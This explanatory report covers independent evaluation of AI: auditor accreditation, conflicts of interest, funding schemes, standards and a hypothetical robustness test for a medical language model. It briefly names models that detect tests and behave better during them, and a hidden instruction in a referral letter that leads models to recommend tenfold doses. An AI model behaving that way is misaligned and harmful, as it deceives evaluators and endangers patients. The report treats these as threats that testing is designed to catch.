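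Kalkar and colleagues propose a professional credential that evaluators would have to renew. An official body would then approve organisations for particular kinds of work, so that one approved to assess AI tutors could not automatically assess AI systems' hacking abilities. At first, the body would check what it already can, such as expertise and written quality procedures, and it would require validated methods once they exist. It would also re-examine some finished evaluations, including a random sample, those with the most at stake and those that drew credible complaints. An evaluator with serious or repeated failings would get no new work while the body reviewed its approval.

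Few figures exist on the number of qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues call the pool small but do not count it, and they note that it overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. This overlap makes it hard to find evaluators who are both skilled and independent, because a strict rule against former employees would exclude some of the most capable testers. Training new evaluators would help, but it would be slow. They would also need more than technical skill, since a full evaluation can require interviews, statistics and knowledge of the place where people use the system.

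### Grading how much an auditor could verify

Even a qualified auditor can only verify what the company lets it see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit of a leading AI company. These levels depend on how much the auditor verified, unlike aviation's assurance levels, which depend on how much harm a failure could do.

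| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
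| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that it did not train its model on hospital records. An auditor at AAL-1 might read the developer's description of the data and try to make the model reproduce a patient's notes. At AAL-2, the auditor might also inspect internal data logs and interview the engineers. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be able to detect forged logs and engineers who lie.

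The scale makes it harder for a company to present a brief outside test as a full audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after the developer changes the model. However, a level describes the depth of an audit, not the auditors' skill, so a poor auditor with excellent access could still miss problems.

They therefore propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the field. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry, in either direction.

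The proposal comes partly from people who would be subject to it. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, all of which assess AI or sell assessments. Brundage led policy work at OpenAI before founding the audit research institute AVERI, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. These authors know the practical obstacles better than most, but they are likely to favour a system that gives private auditors a large role.

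### The conditions evaluators set for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has set rules for its own members. Stosz and colleagues wrote them in AEF-1, a document whose full title begins "Minimum Operating Conditions". Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum and that the rules date from 4 December 2025. SecureBio, a member that helped develop AEF-1, describes how it applies each condition.

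| Condition | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Enough access and resources | Asks for a version of the model without safeguards, and states in its public report if its access was too limited |
| Few conflicts of interest | Takes money from companies only to cover costs, and in some cases none; never accepts payment that depends on the results |
| Control of the analysis | Chooses the methods and writes its public report itself |
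| Openness about methods and results | Lists the tests, settings, model version and time available |
| Protection of sensitive information | Removes dangerous details and trade secrets, but lets no developer remove an unfavourable finding |

SecureBio also states whether anything it removed affects its conclusions. This is useful because readers otherwise can't tell whether a redacted paragraph contained dangerous instructions or evidence of a failure.

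An evaluator can keep such promises only if its contract allows it, and OpenAI's 2025 terms let the company veto publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection before a review begins. Otherwise, a developer could restrict access just as the evaluator started to follow up a worrying result. An advance agreement can still leave gaps, because nobody can predict every record an evaluator will need.

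In a September 2026 letter, the AI Evaluator Forum set minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside leading AI companies. These companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. They should also bring in several evaluators with different views and let them report where they disagree. The ban on other significant business could exclude large consulting firms. That month, Anthropic chose one such firm, Accenture, as a partner for embedded evaluation. Whether Accenture would qualify depends on what else it sells to Anthropic.

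The Forum's critics doubt that its members are independent in the first place. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that donors and staff moves tie many of them to the AI industry. One example is Guidelight, whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) lists gaps in AEF-1:

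- It does not catch recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers.
- It requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership but does not expressly forbid a competitor to control them.
- It lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- It cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluator.

Bak-Coleman describes an invented evaluator who has given his shares in an AI company to his sister. He then assesses the company while she offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 bars people from an evaluation if an immediate family member directly owns shares in the company, so the sister's shares could disqualify him if she counts as immediate family. The job offer is the more serious gap, and the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would help to close it. Donors could also disclose their investments.

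The need for future access is much harder to deal with because it doesn't depend on anything the evaluator owns. SecureBio could refuse every payment and still fear that it would lose early access to the next model if it wrote a harsh report. Disclosure would only tell readers that this pressure exists. Removing it would require someone other than the developer to decide who gets access.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) extends this reasoning by treating independence as a property of the whole arrangement, including who controls the computers, the funding and the model. In a joint international test of AI agents, Kenya had access to the models only through the exercise, and the public record does not show how long that access lasted. Kenya's testers could have been impartial and still unable to repeat the test on their own. The paper proposes giving each participant direct access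 to the models and computing power on written terms that last several years.

Evaluators with no financial tie to developers may still share their blind spots. Kalkar and colleagues admit that researchers do not yet know how to measure such ideological conflicts. Using several evaluators reduces this problem only if they think differently from one another.

### Should a company choose and pay its own assessor?

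Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies of their choice to grade them. Kalkar and colleagues explain that a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another that would give it. Agencies therefore had a reason to be lenient, because a strict one could lose customers. Investors relied on the grades, so they bought risky securities that carried the top rating. These securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

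*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds the example of the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. The paper cites research showing that such incentives bias financial auditors towards results that management likes, even without outright fraud.

A maker can get an unsafe product passed by shopping for an assessor, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a triage tool is too dangerous to use, and each assessor has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the assessors' mistakes are independent, a maker that tries five of them and publishes only the best report has a 67% chance of getting a pass. Rules against bribes and consulting fees would not change this figure.

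The comparison with rating agencies only partly fits today's AI evaluations. Most evaluators' reports contain no grade that gives a company access to a market, and some evaluators accept no fee, so companies have less reason to shop around for a lenient evaluator. They will have more reason if laws reward companies for a favourable report, as Connecticut's pilot scheme does by giving them some support in civil lawsuits.

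Clients also choose and pay certifiers, who have had much longer to develop safeguards. The rules that NABCB reproduces include these:

- A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits under any name.
- Someone who has advised a client normally has to wait two years before helping to audit it.
- The certifier must examine its own income and show that financial pressure does not affect its decisions.
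- It must consult a balanced group of interested parties about threats to its impartiality.

These rules apply to certifiers of management systems. ISO/IEC 17065 has similar rules for product certifiers, including a ban on consultancy for clients. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also makes it harder to shop around for an assessor. A maker cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and when it applies to a new one, it must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. In the triage example, the second assessor would know that the first had refused.

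None of this stops a client from moving to a more lenient certifier when its contract ends. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always suspect partiality in a "pay-for-play business", and that accreditors are there to make sure everyone follows the rules. Accreditors can catch a certifier that sells advice to its clients, but they would find it much harder to notice an auditor who asks a valuable customer slightly easier questions.

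### Other ways to pay

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing schemes in which the assessed company has less control over the money.

| Scheme | How it works | Weakness as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of US financial auditors | Public companies and brokers pay a compulsory fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | The fee pays for the overseer; companies still hire their own auditors |
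| Drug approval | Drug makers pay fees that fund the FDA's review | The makers still run the clinical trials that the FDA reviews |
| "Skilled person" reviews in British finance | The regulator can require an expert review at the firm's expense, and can choose the expert | AI has no agreed trigger for such a review, which may come only after something has gone wrong |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about online content | Meta put $130 million, intended to last six years, into a trust that holds the members' contracts | The board depends on Meta to top up the trust |
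| International Accord on factory safety | Clothing brands pay into a joint programme on a sliding scale | Brands join voluntarily |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and the motor industry share the cost, and separate committees evaluate the research | It needs public money as well as strict separation of funders and reviewers |

The two American fees are the best precedents for making companies pay, but neither is a precedent for a central body assigning an assessor to every company. The British reviews come closer because the regulator can appoint the reviewer, but it uses this power on particular firms, not across a whole industry.

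Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on 2025 spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, they estimate contributions of about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel.

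These contributions would be small for the companies and very large for most evaluators. But Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, to start the fund. A company could leave after a damaging report. If four companies paid equal shares and one left, the fund would lose a quarter of its income, and evaluators would know this when they wrote about any of the four.

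Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that compels companies to pay. They would also divide the work so that no organisation both makes the rules and applies them. For the hospital's triage tool, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers decide which uses of AI need an independent evaluation, and a standards body sets minimum requirements for it.
2. A designation body approves organisations that are competent to evaluate medical AI, and checks the quality of their work. It does no evaluations itself.
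3. The maker pays a fee into a common fund, based partly on how complex the evaluation will be.
4. A separately governed fund administrator invites approved evaluators to submit plans. Its committee first rejects any that are technically inadequate and compares prices only among the rest. The maker can object to an evaluator that lacks expertise or has a conflict of interest, but can't choose one.
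5. The evaluator follows its plan, and the administrator pays it for completing each stage. It earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.
6. The maker and the designation body receive the full report, while the public gets a statement of what the evaluator tested, the result and its limits. Regulators, courts and buyers decide what to do about it.

The administrator does not see the findings, so it can't reward evaluators for what they find. If the maker disputes a result, other approved evaluators review it at the fund's expense. A separate authority settles disputes about access, and its decisions bind both sides. This would let the evaluator get records and later assignments without relying on the maker's goodwill, which AEF-1 cannot do.

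The design has two weaknesses. The fund administrator would operate under the designation body, so they would share a parent organisation despite being governed by different people. Political pressure on that parent could affect both who may evaluate and who gets the work. Rotation also requires several qualified candidates. If only two organisations in a country can test whether a model would help someone make a virus, a committee has little choice, and it has none if one is excluded over a conflict of interest.

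Most of the necessary institutions do not exist, and Kalkar and colleagues do not estimate what they would cost. The paper's main argument is that evaluation should cover ordinary business uses as well as the most advanced models. This would enlarge the market for Chowdhury's company, which provides evaluation services. The argument is still good, because hospitals and schools need evidence about the products they use, and a fund that served only a few leading developers would not provide it.

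The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single clearinghouse to both accredit and fund evaluators. One organisation would be quicker to set up than Kalkar and colleagues' system, but it would have a reason to overlook the failings of evaluators it had approved and paid. The Federation justifies the plan by saying that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This is overstated, since CAISI tested DeepSeek's open-weight model without needing permission, but it is closer to the truth for closed models before their release.

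Any compulsory fund will need a new law and probably years of preparation. A public register is a smaller reform that could deal with evaluator shopping much sooner. Developers and evaluators would record each evaluation before it starts, and later note whether the evaluator finished and published it. The maker of the dangerous triage tool could still try five evaluators, but the hospital would see that four of them had published nothing.

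## How can evaluation methods and standards feed into each other?

A public register would show that a company had left a bad evaluation unpublished, but nobody would have to act on the evaluations it listed. A test result has more influence when a standards committee adopts the method behind it or a regulator accepts it as evidence. Evaluators need standards too, because laboratories can't compare their results until they agree on what they are measuring. Car safety has already gone through this process with automatic emergency braking, which began as an optional extra in a consumer rating and is now compulsory in Europe.

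### How emergency braking became compulsory

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not. Euro NCAP, an organisation backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has published safety ratings of new cars since 1997. Euro NCAP tested AEB well before any law required cars to have it.

| Date | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Special awards for new safety technology, including AEB | Euro NCAP |
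| 2014 | AEB tests against other cars count towards the star rating | Euro NCAP |
| 2015 | An analysis of crash records finds 38% fewer rear-end crashes in cars with low-speed AEB | Fildes and colleagues |
| 2016 and 2018 | Ratings add tests with pedestrians, then cyclists | Euro NCAP |
| June 2019 | Adoption of UN Regulation No. 152, on AEB in cars and vans | The UN's forum for vehicle regulations |
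| November 2019 | Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 makes AEB compulsory | EU lawmakers |
| January 2020 | UN Regulation No. 152 enters into force | Countries that apply it |
| July 2022 | New types of car need AEB that reacts to other vehicles | Approval authorities |
| July 2024 | All new cars need it, and new types must also react to pedestrians and cyclists | Approval authorities |
| July 2026 | All new cars must react to pedestrians and cyclists | Approval authorities |

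Euro NCAP's ratings gave carmakers a commercial reason to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB), and once enough cars had it, researchers could check whether it prevented crashes. By 2019, regulators could see that AEB worked and that ordinary cars could carry it. The UN regulation uses the same kind of test as Euro NCAP, such as driving at a stationary car or a crossing pedestrian. It sets a minimum standard at speeds up to 60 km/h, while Euro NCAP awards points for doing better and has kept making its tests harder.

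Euro NCAP deserves only part of the credit, because regulators had their own experience with emergency braking. A 2009 EU law had already required it on new types of heavy lorries and buses from 2013.

AI evaluators could copy the order of events, but not much else. Autonomous emergency braking (AEB) does one thing, and a tester can measure the result in kilometres per hour. A medical language model answers any question, and clinicians may disagree about which answers are harmful. Euro NCAP can also publish its whole protocol, because a car can pass only by actually stopping in front of the dummy. If an evaluator publishes its questions, a model can learn the answers without becoming any safer.

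Researchers could validate automatic emergency braking (AEB) against crash records, but hospitals rarely record whether a chatbot's advice contributed to an injury. About nine years also passed between the first AEB awards and the UN regulation, and developers would replace a language model many times in that period.

Even automatic emergency braking (AEB) shows the danger of a narrow test. In 2019, the American Automobile Association tested four cars with pedestrian detection and found that the systems were ineffective at night, when many pedestrians are killed.

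### From a shared method to an international standard

The slowest route is also the most thorough. For AI tests, it would go roughly like this:

1. Evaluators use a method, publish it and find out whether other teams get similar results.
2. A group of institutes writes common guidance, as NIST and the International Network did for automated tests.
3. A national standards body proposes a project, and the members of SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, vote on whether to take it up.
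4. A working group writes a technical specification, a lighter kind of document for subjects that are still developing.
5. After some years of use, SC 42 decides whether to turn the specification into a full standard, revise it or withdraw it.
6. If the standard is to support the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC adopt or adapt it, and the European Commission decides whether to cite it.

New methods keep reaching the second step. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on draft guidance on measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST has begun using for AI.

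Turning guidance into a committee draft can take years, because experts from many countries start without a text to work from. NIST is trying to shorten this process with "zero drafts". It collects comments on a topic, publishes an outline, writes a full draft, revises it and then submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The project began in March 2025 with four possible topics, of which NIST chose two.

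The draft on public documentation for models and datasets is further along. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), it was the first one NIST released. Comments closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST has said the next revision may be final. The draft on testing was still an outline when NIST updated the project's page on 30 July 2026, more than ten months after comments on that outline were due.

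NIST's *Outline* (2025) separates terms that people in AI often mix up. Evaluation means finding out how far something meets set criteria. Testing is one way to do that, using a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether it suits its intended use. An AI assistant for a hospital could meet every written requirement and so pass verification, but fail validation because the requirements assumed that nurses type in full sentences when they don't.

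The planned standard would help organisations choose methods without prescribing any, because NIST thinks the field is changing too quickly. NIST will submit the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 accepts it, NIST will have no more influence over the text than a typical contributor. This protects the consensus procedure, but a zero draft then saves time only at the beginning, because countries that dislike the American text can still take years to rewrite it.

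### What the ISO/IEC 42119 series covers

SC 42 is already writing a series on AI testing with the committee responsible for software testing standards. Of the parts mentioned below, only ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, a technical specification from November 2025, had been published as of the latest listings. It explains how to apply the existing software testing standards to AI and how to choose tests according to risk.

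Part 3 covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. SC 42 got the first draft back for more work in October 2025 (ISO, 2025). ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* shows that a second draft reached the formal approval stage on 6 February 2026, but ANSI's web store still listed it as a draft in August.

The parts that matter most for language models are at an earlier stage of development. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will give guidance on planning and carrying out red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. SC 42 registered the project in April 2025, and DIN still listed it at that stage in late August 2026. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* covers red-teaming for systems that take text and generate text, including how to interpret and document the results. A working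 group had prepared a draft by June 2026.

Part 8 is a good example of practice becoming a standard. Singapore first developed a testing toolkit, AI Verify, and a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It then proposed an international project based on them and hosted SC 42's April 2026 meeting, which Enterprise Singapore expected more than 250 experts to attend (*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). Enterprise Singapore calls Part 8 a new international standard, but ISO lists it as a future technical specification, so a hospital that wants to cite it in a contract will have to wait until it is published.

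### When a standard or regulator adopts an outside test

A standards committee can cite an existing test instead of writing its own. The test's owner publishes a numbered version, the committee checks it, and the standard refers to that version. A dated reference keeps the standard tied to that version even if the test later changes, while an undated reference automatically brings in each new version. Undated references suit a fast-moving field, but they give the test's owner some of the committee's power.

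ISO's rules and habits make this harder for AI. NIST's outline limits the normative references, the documents a reader must follow to apply the standard, to existing ISO documents. So an evaluator's benchmark could appear as an example but not as a requirement. The committee can instead set conditions that any test must meet and let a regulator name the tests that meet them.

A regulator can also accept a test without waiting for a standard. The FDA's Medical Device Development Tools programme is a closer precedent for this than the usual model, EASA's acceptance of industry standards in aviation. Under the programme, the FDA examines a measurement method and can qualify it for a stated context of use. Device makers can then use the method in that context without proving again that it works. To qualify a test of dosing advice, an evaluator would have to submit evidence that the score predicts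 something about patient care. The FDA would review that evidence, and each maker would run the test and submit its own result. Qualification wouldn't set a pass mark, so FDA reviewers would still have to decide whether each device was good enough.

### The EU code's demands on evaluators

The European Union has taken a middle course for the most capable general-purpose models. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for developers of models that could pose risks across the whole EU. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

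Under this chapter, signatories agree to evaluate their models rigorously, which means paying attention to three properties:

- **Internal validity.** The result is correct for the conditions of the test. Evaluators need enough samples and must check that test questions did not leak into the training data.
- **External validity.** The result says something about how the model behaves outside the test.
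- **Reproducibility.** Others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Besides testing the model themselves, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if the developer searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. This second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but the developer judges who is qualified, so it could also avoid outside evaluation by searching half-heartedly.

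The code sets no minimum sample size and no method for showing external validity, so two developers could meet its terms with evidence of very different quality. Standards could provide both. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published, so lawmakers meant standards to follow. The Commission had not requested any for these models by October 2026.

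More detailed guidance on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) would help prepare for standards. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) turned a commitment about who manages risk inside a company into a detailed checklist. A similar checklist for evaluations would give a standards committee a starting point.

### Putting a test result into an assurance case

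An assurance case uses test results as evidence for a safety claim. The maker states the claim, lists what has to be true for it to hold, and attaches evidence to each item. The evaluator supplies some of this evidence and states its limits. An assessor checks whether the evidence supports the claim, and a regulator or hospital decides whether to accept it.

Suppose the maker of a hospital AI assistant claims that no more than 0.5% of dosing questions will result in a patient receiving a harmful dose. An outside test shows that the model gives a harmful answer to at most 3% of such questions, and a separate study shows that pharmacists catch 90% of these answers. Multiplying 3% by the remaining 10% gives at most 0.3%, which is within the claimed 0.5%.

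If pharmacists catch only 80%, the figure is 0.6% and the claim fails. The weak point is therefore the study of pharmacists, and the assessor should ask how the researchers did it. The pharmacists may have known someone was watching. They may also miss plausible errors more often than obvious ones, and a newer model may make mostly plausible errors. When the maker updates the model, it has to check the study as well as repeat the test of the model.

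### Recognition across borders

A company that sells a product in ten countries doesn't want it evaluated ten times. For results to count abroad, an accreditation body must first confirm that a laboratory can do a particular test. Accreditation bodies in other countries then check that body's work and agree to treat its accreditations as equal to their own. Finally, the regulator in each country has to accept the results, and the agreement between accreditation bodies doesn't oblige it to.

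Chemical regulators have worked this way since 1981, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, decided that members must accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its rules on good laboratory practice. This avoids repeated tests, but each regulator still draws its own conclusions from the data and decides what risk is acceptable, so one can ban a chemical that another allows.

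On 14 October 2026, Singapore's media and technology authority announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Foreign regulators would still have to decide whether to accept those firms' results, and they may have good reasons to ask for more evidence. A test of a medical model in English may be weak evidence of the quality of its advice in Finnish, and the developer may serve a different version of the model in each region. A Finnish hospital could use a foreign laboratory's report only if the report identified the exact version and language tested.

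### Incidents and failed tests

The Volkswagen scandal shows how an outside test can expose a flaw in an official one. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emission limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test and reduced pollution during it. Researchers who tested the cars on ordinary roads found much higher emissions, and American regulators accused the company of cheating in September 2015. The flaw was in the test conditions, so changing the emission limit would not have fixed it. The EU, which had already been working on road tests, made them part of the approval of new car types from September 2017.

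Governments have recently introduced AI tests soon after incidents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes a toolkit that followed reports of agents acting in unintended ways. The toolkit checks, among other things, which tools an agent uses and which data it accesses. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August 2026, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. The timing alone does not prove that the breaches caused the tests.

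Incidents can reliably improve a test only if a hospital reports the harmful answer, the maker or an authority finds out why the model gave it, and somebody passes the finding to the people who maintain the test. The maintainers can then add similar cases within weeks. The standards committee needs to act only if the test was measuring the wrong thing.

Incident reporting is the weakest part of the exchange between evaluation methods and standards. Agarwal and Nene's *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that the main public databases of AI incidents define an incident differently and have no common way of grading severity, so their records are hard to combine. According to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), SC 42 has a project on a common data format for incident reports, numbered 25870, and NIST is providing an editor. A common format would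 make reports easier to combine, but it would not give companies a reason to file them.

### The five-layer model

Agarwal and Nene use two cases, incident reporting and fairness, for a model of how law, standards and tests fit together. Fairness has had far more attention.

| Layer | Main owner | Fairness | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laws and policies | Governments and international organisations | The AI Act's rules on bias | Duties for some high-risk systems, but no universal structure |
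| 2. Standards | Standards organisations | An ISO/IEC report on bias | No accepted definition of an incident |
| 3. Assessment procedures | Standards organisations | IEEE and ITU drafts | Each database has its own |
| 4. Tools and metrics | Academics, researchers and industry | Several open-source toolkits | Mostly manual entry |
| 5. Certification | Developers and auditors | A few schemes | None |

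The model is an academic proposal and is mainly useful for showing gaps. A law that requires "fairness" achieves little if layers 2 to 4 are empty, because each auditor will choose a different measure.

India has nearly all the layers in place for fairness. Its telecommunications standards centre published a fairness standard in 2023 that includes assessment procedures, and the government is funding a tool, Nishpaksh, to carry them out. The standard covers only tabular data and supervised learning, so it cannot yet be used to assess a chatbot. Agarwal's account of the scheme is well informed but not independent, because Agarwal works for the government department that oversees the centre.

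In the diagram, requirements flow down from law to certification. In the Volkswagen case, however, a measurement at layer 4 showed that an official procedure at layer 3 was inadequate. The model would be more useful if it included someone responsible for reporting such findings to the layers above. It also has no separate place for the accreditors who check the auditors.

Still, the line between layers 3 and 4 is in the right place, because it leaves the procedure to committees and the tools, which need to change more often, to researchers.

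### A robustness test in two parts

In *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), NIST similarly ranked test methods and metrics among the topics that are urgent and ready for standards, but said test datasets needed more scientific work first. Its March 2026 slides kept that ranking. The plan treats datasets and benchmarks as tools that can accompany a finished standard to help people apply it.

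The hypothetical design below applies this approach to a medical language model. It tests robustness, which here means giving safe dosing advice even when someone words the question badly or tries to mislead the model.

| Part of the test | Where it belongs | Who can change it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | The standard | The standards committee | Every few years |
| Sampling rules | The standard | The standards committee | Every few years |
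| Treatment of uncertainty | The standard | The standards committee | Every few years |
| Reporting rules | The standard | The standards committee | Every few years |
| Test questions | A dated release | The maintainer | Twice a year |
| Attack methods | A dated release | The maintainer | Within weeks if necessary |

**Construct.** The standard defines what the test measures, which is how often a change to a question that makes no clinical difference turns a safe answer into a harmful one. It also defines "harmful" advice as advice that would probably injure a patient who followed it. For example, a nurse might ask in a full sentence whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen, or type "pt on warf, ibup ok?", and the right answer is the same. Deliberate attacks need a separate score because an attacker looks for whatever works, while typing errors happen by chance. The attack score is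 the share of tasks on which the most successful attack method in the current release gets a harmful answer within a fixed number of attempts.

The questions come from anonymised records, drawn at random from each type of ward at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Clinicians confirm that rewording the questions has not changed the correct answers. The standard sets these rules and the minimum number of questions, but does not contain the questions.

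Suppose an evaluator draws 600 questions and the model answers 580 of them safely in their original wording. The evaluator rewords each of the 580 in five ways, and 58 of the 2,900 new answers (2%) are harmful. A model that fails one version of a question is more likely to fail the others, so the 95% margin of error is wider than the 0.5 percentage points or so that it would be if the answers were independent. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.4, the design effect is 2.6, so the 2,900 answers give an estimate only as precise as about 1,115 independent answers would. The margin is then about 0.8 points, which gives an interval from 1.2% to 2.8%.

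The standard should also require a control for the randomness in a model's answers, in which the evaluator asks each original question five more times, unchanged. If 29 of those 2,900 answers (1%) are harmful, about half of the apparent fragility is ordinary randomness. A maker that saw only the 2% figure might waste months training its model to handle abbreviations.

ISO and IEC are already working on this kind of calculation. In February 2026, BSI published a draft on statistical methods, ISO/IEC 24029-3, titled *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026).

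Each report gives both scores, the interval, the control result, the exact model version and the test release, but no judgment on whether the product is good enough. A health regulator would set the limit for that, and if the limit were 3%, this model would pass narrowly on wording.

The maintainer publishes test questions and attack methods in numbered releases, without changing the sections of the standard above. It could classify the attack methods using a common scheme, such as NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to limit them. NIST (2026) published the draft on 9 November to inform other standards and will take comments until 18 December.

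Suppose someone discovers that an instruction hidden in a referral letter makes many models recommend ten times the correct dose. The maintainer adds this attack to the test within weeks, and a model's attack score rises from 4% to 30%. The hospital now knows about a danger it was already exposed to, even though the model has not become worse. Makers would have to report the new score at once, but it would count towards a legal pass mark only after the regulator had checked that the new release of the test followed the standard. This check addresses the objection that an outside group could change the law by changing a test.

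New questions can also be harder or easier than the old ones by accident. To correct for this, the maintainer runs each release on a few open-weight models that never change. If their rates of harmful answers rise from 2%, 4% and 6% to 3%, 6% and 9%, the new questions are about one and a half times as hard. A product whose rate also rose from 2% to 3% has probably stayed the same.

The design will eventually need to change. If hospitals let a model write prescriptions directly, a test of its answers will miss errors in its actions, and the committee will have to redefine what the test measures.

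### Keeping the test hard to game

A maker can do well on a published test by training on its questions. It can also build or train a model that detects the test and behaves better during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Keeping the questions secret prevents a maker from training on them, but the model can still detect the test. To address this, an evaluator has to make the test resemble ordinary use and compare the results with a sample of real conversations from hospitals.

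NIST has long used secret test data. In its face recognition tests, developers submit software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with images the developers never see. A separate series of standards, ISO/IEC 19795, covers how to test biometric systems and report the results, so biometrics has had something like the two-part design for years.

Language models are harder to test this way because leading developers seldom hand over the model itself. The evaluator usually sends its questions to the developer's servers. If each test uses 600 questions drawn at random from a pool of 6,000, a developer tested ten times will have received about 65% of the pool (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the evaluator would struggle to detect a breach. Replacing part of the pool with every release is safer.

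Secret questions can also leak through the scores. Suppose a maker submits 20 equally good versions of its model, each with a true harmful answer rate of 4%, and the evaluator tests each on 500 questions. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of them will score about 2.4% by chance alone. The maker can then present that version as a clear improvement. To prevent this, the maintainer can limit the number of attempts, and the evaluator can use new questions for the final score.

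When test questions are secret, an honest company that fails because of a mistake in the answer key can't see what went wrong. An independent panel of clinicians could hear appeals and inspect the disputed questions in confidence. The maintainer could also publish retired questions so that outsiders can check whether past tests were fair.

The maintainer therefore needs clinicians, security staff and money every year, yet its work produces nothing it can sell. Agarwal and Nene similarly argue that building India's fairness tool might not be profitable when free tools exist, so government funding matters. A developers' association could afford the work, but its members would be writing the tests for their own systems. A standards body would be more neutral, but its volunteer committees are poorly suited to guarding secrets or issuing an update within weeks.

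A public measurement laboratory, such as NIST or France's LNE, seems the best choice to run the test. It could charge model makers a fixed fee for each test and commission questions from hospitals in several countries. A second institution would need to be able to take over, because a government can cut a laboratory's budget or change its priorities, and if nobody updates the test, its questions will soon be in every model's training data.

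## What makes companies adopt certification or outside evaluation?

A public laboratory could run an excellent test of dosing advice and still have few customers. Testing costs money, may delay a release and can produce an embarrassing result, so a company needs a reason to submit its product. Sometimes the law requires testing. Otherwise, the company must expect a benefit, such as a stronger position in court, a contract, cheaper insurance or a better reputation than its rivals.

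### Which incentives favour which kind of assessment

| Incentive | Usually favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Certification and audits | Lawmakers can describe them years ahead without naming a test |
| Legal benefit | Certification and audits | A court or authority can easily recognise a certificate |
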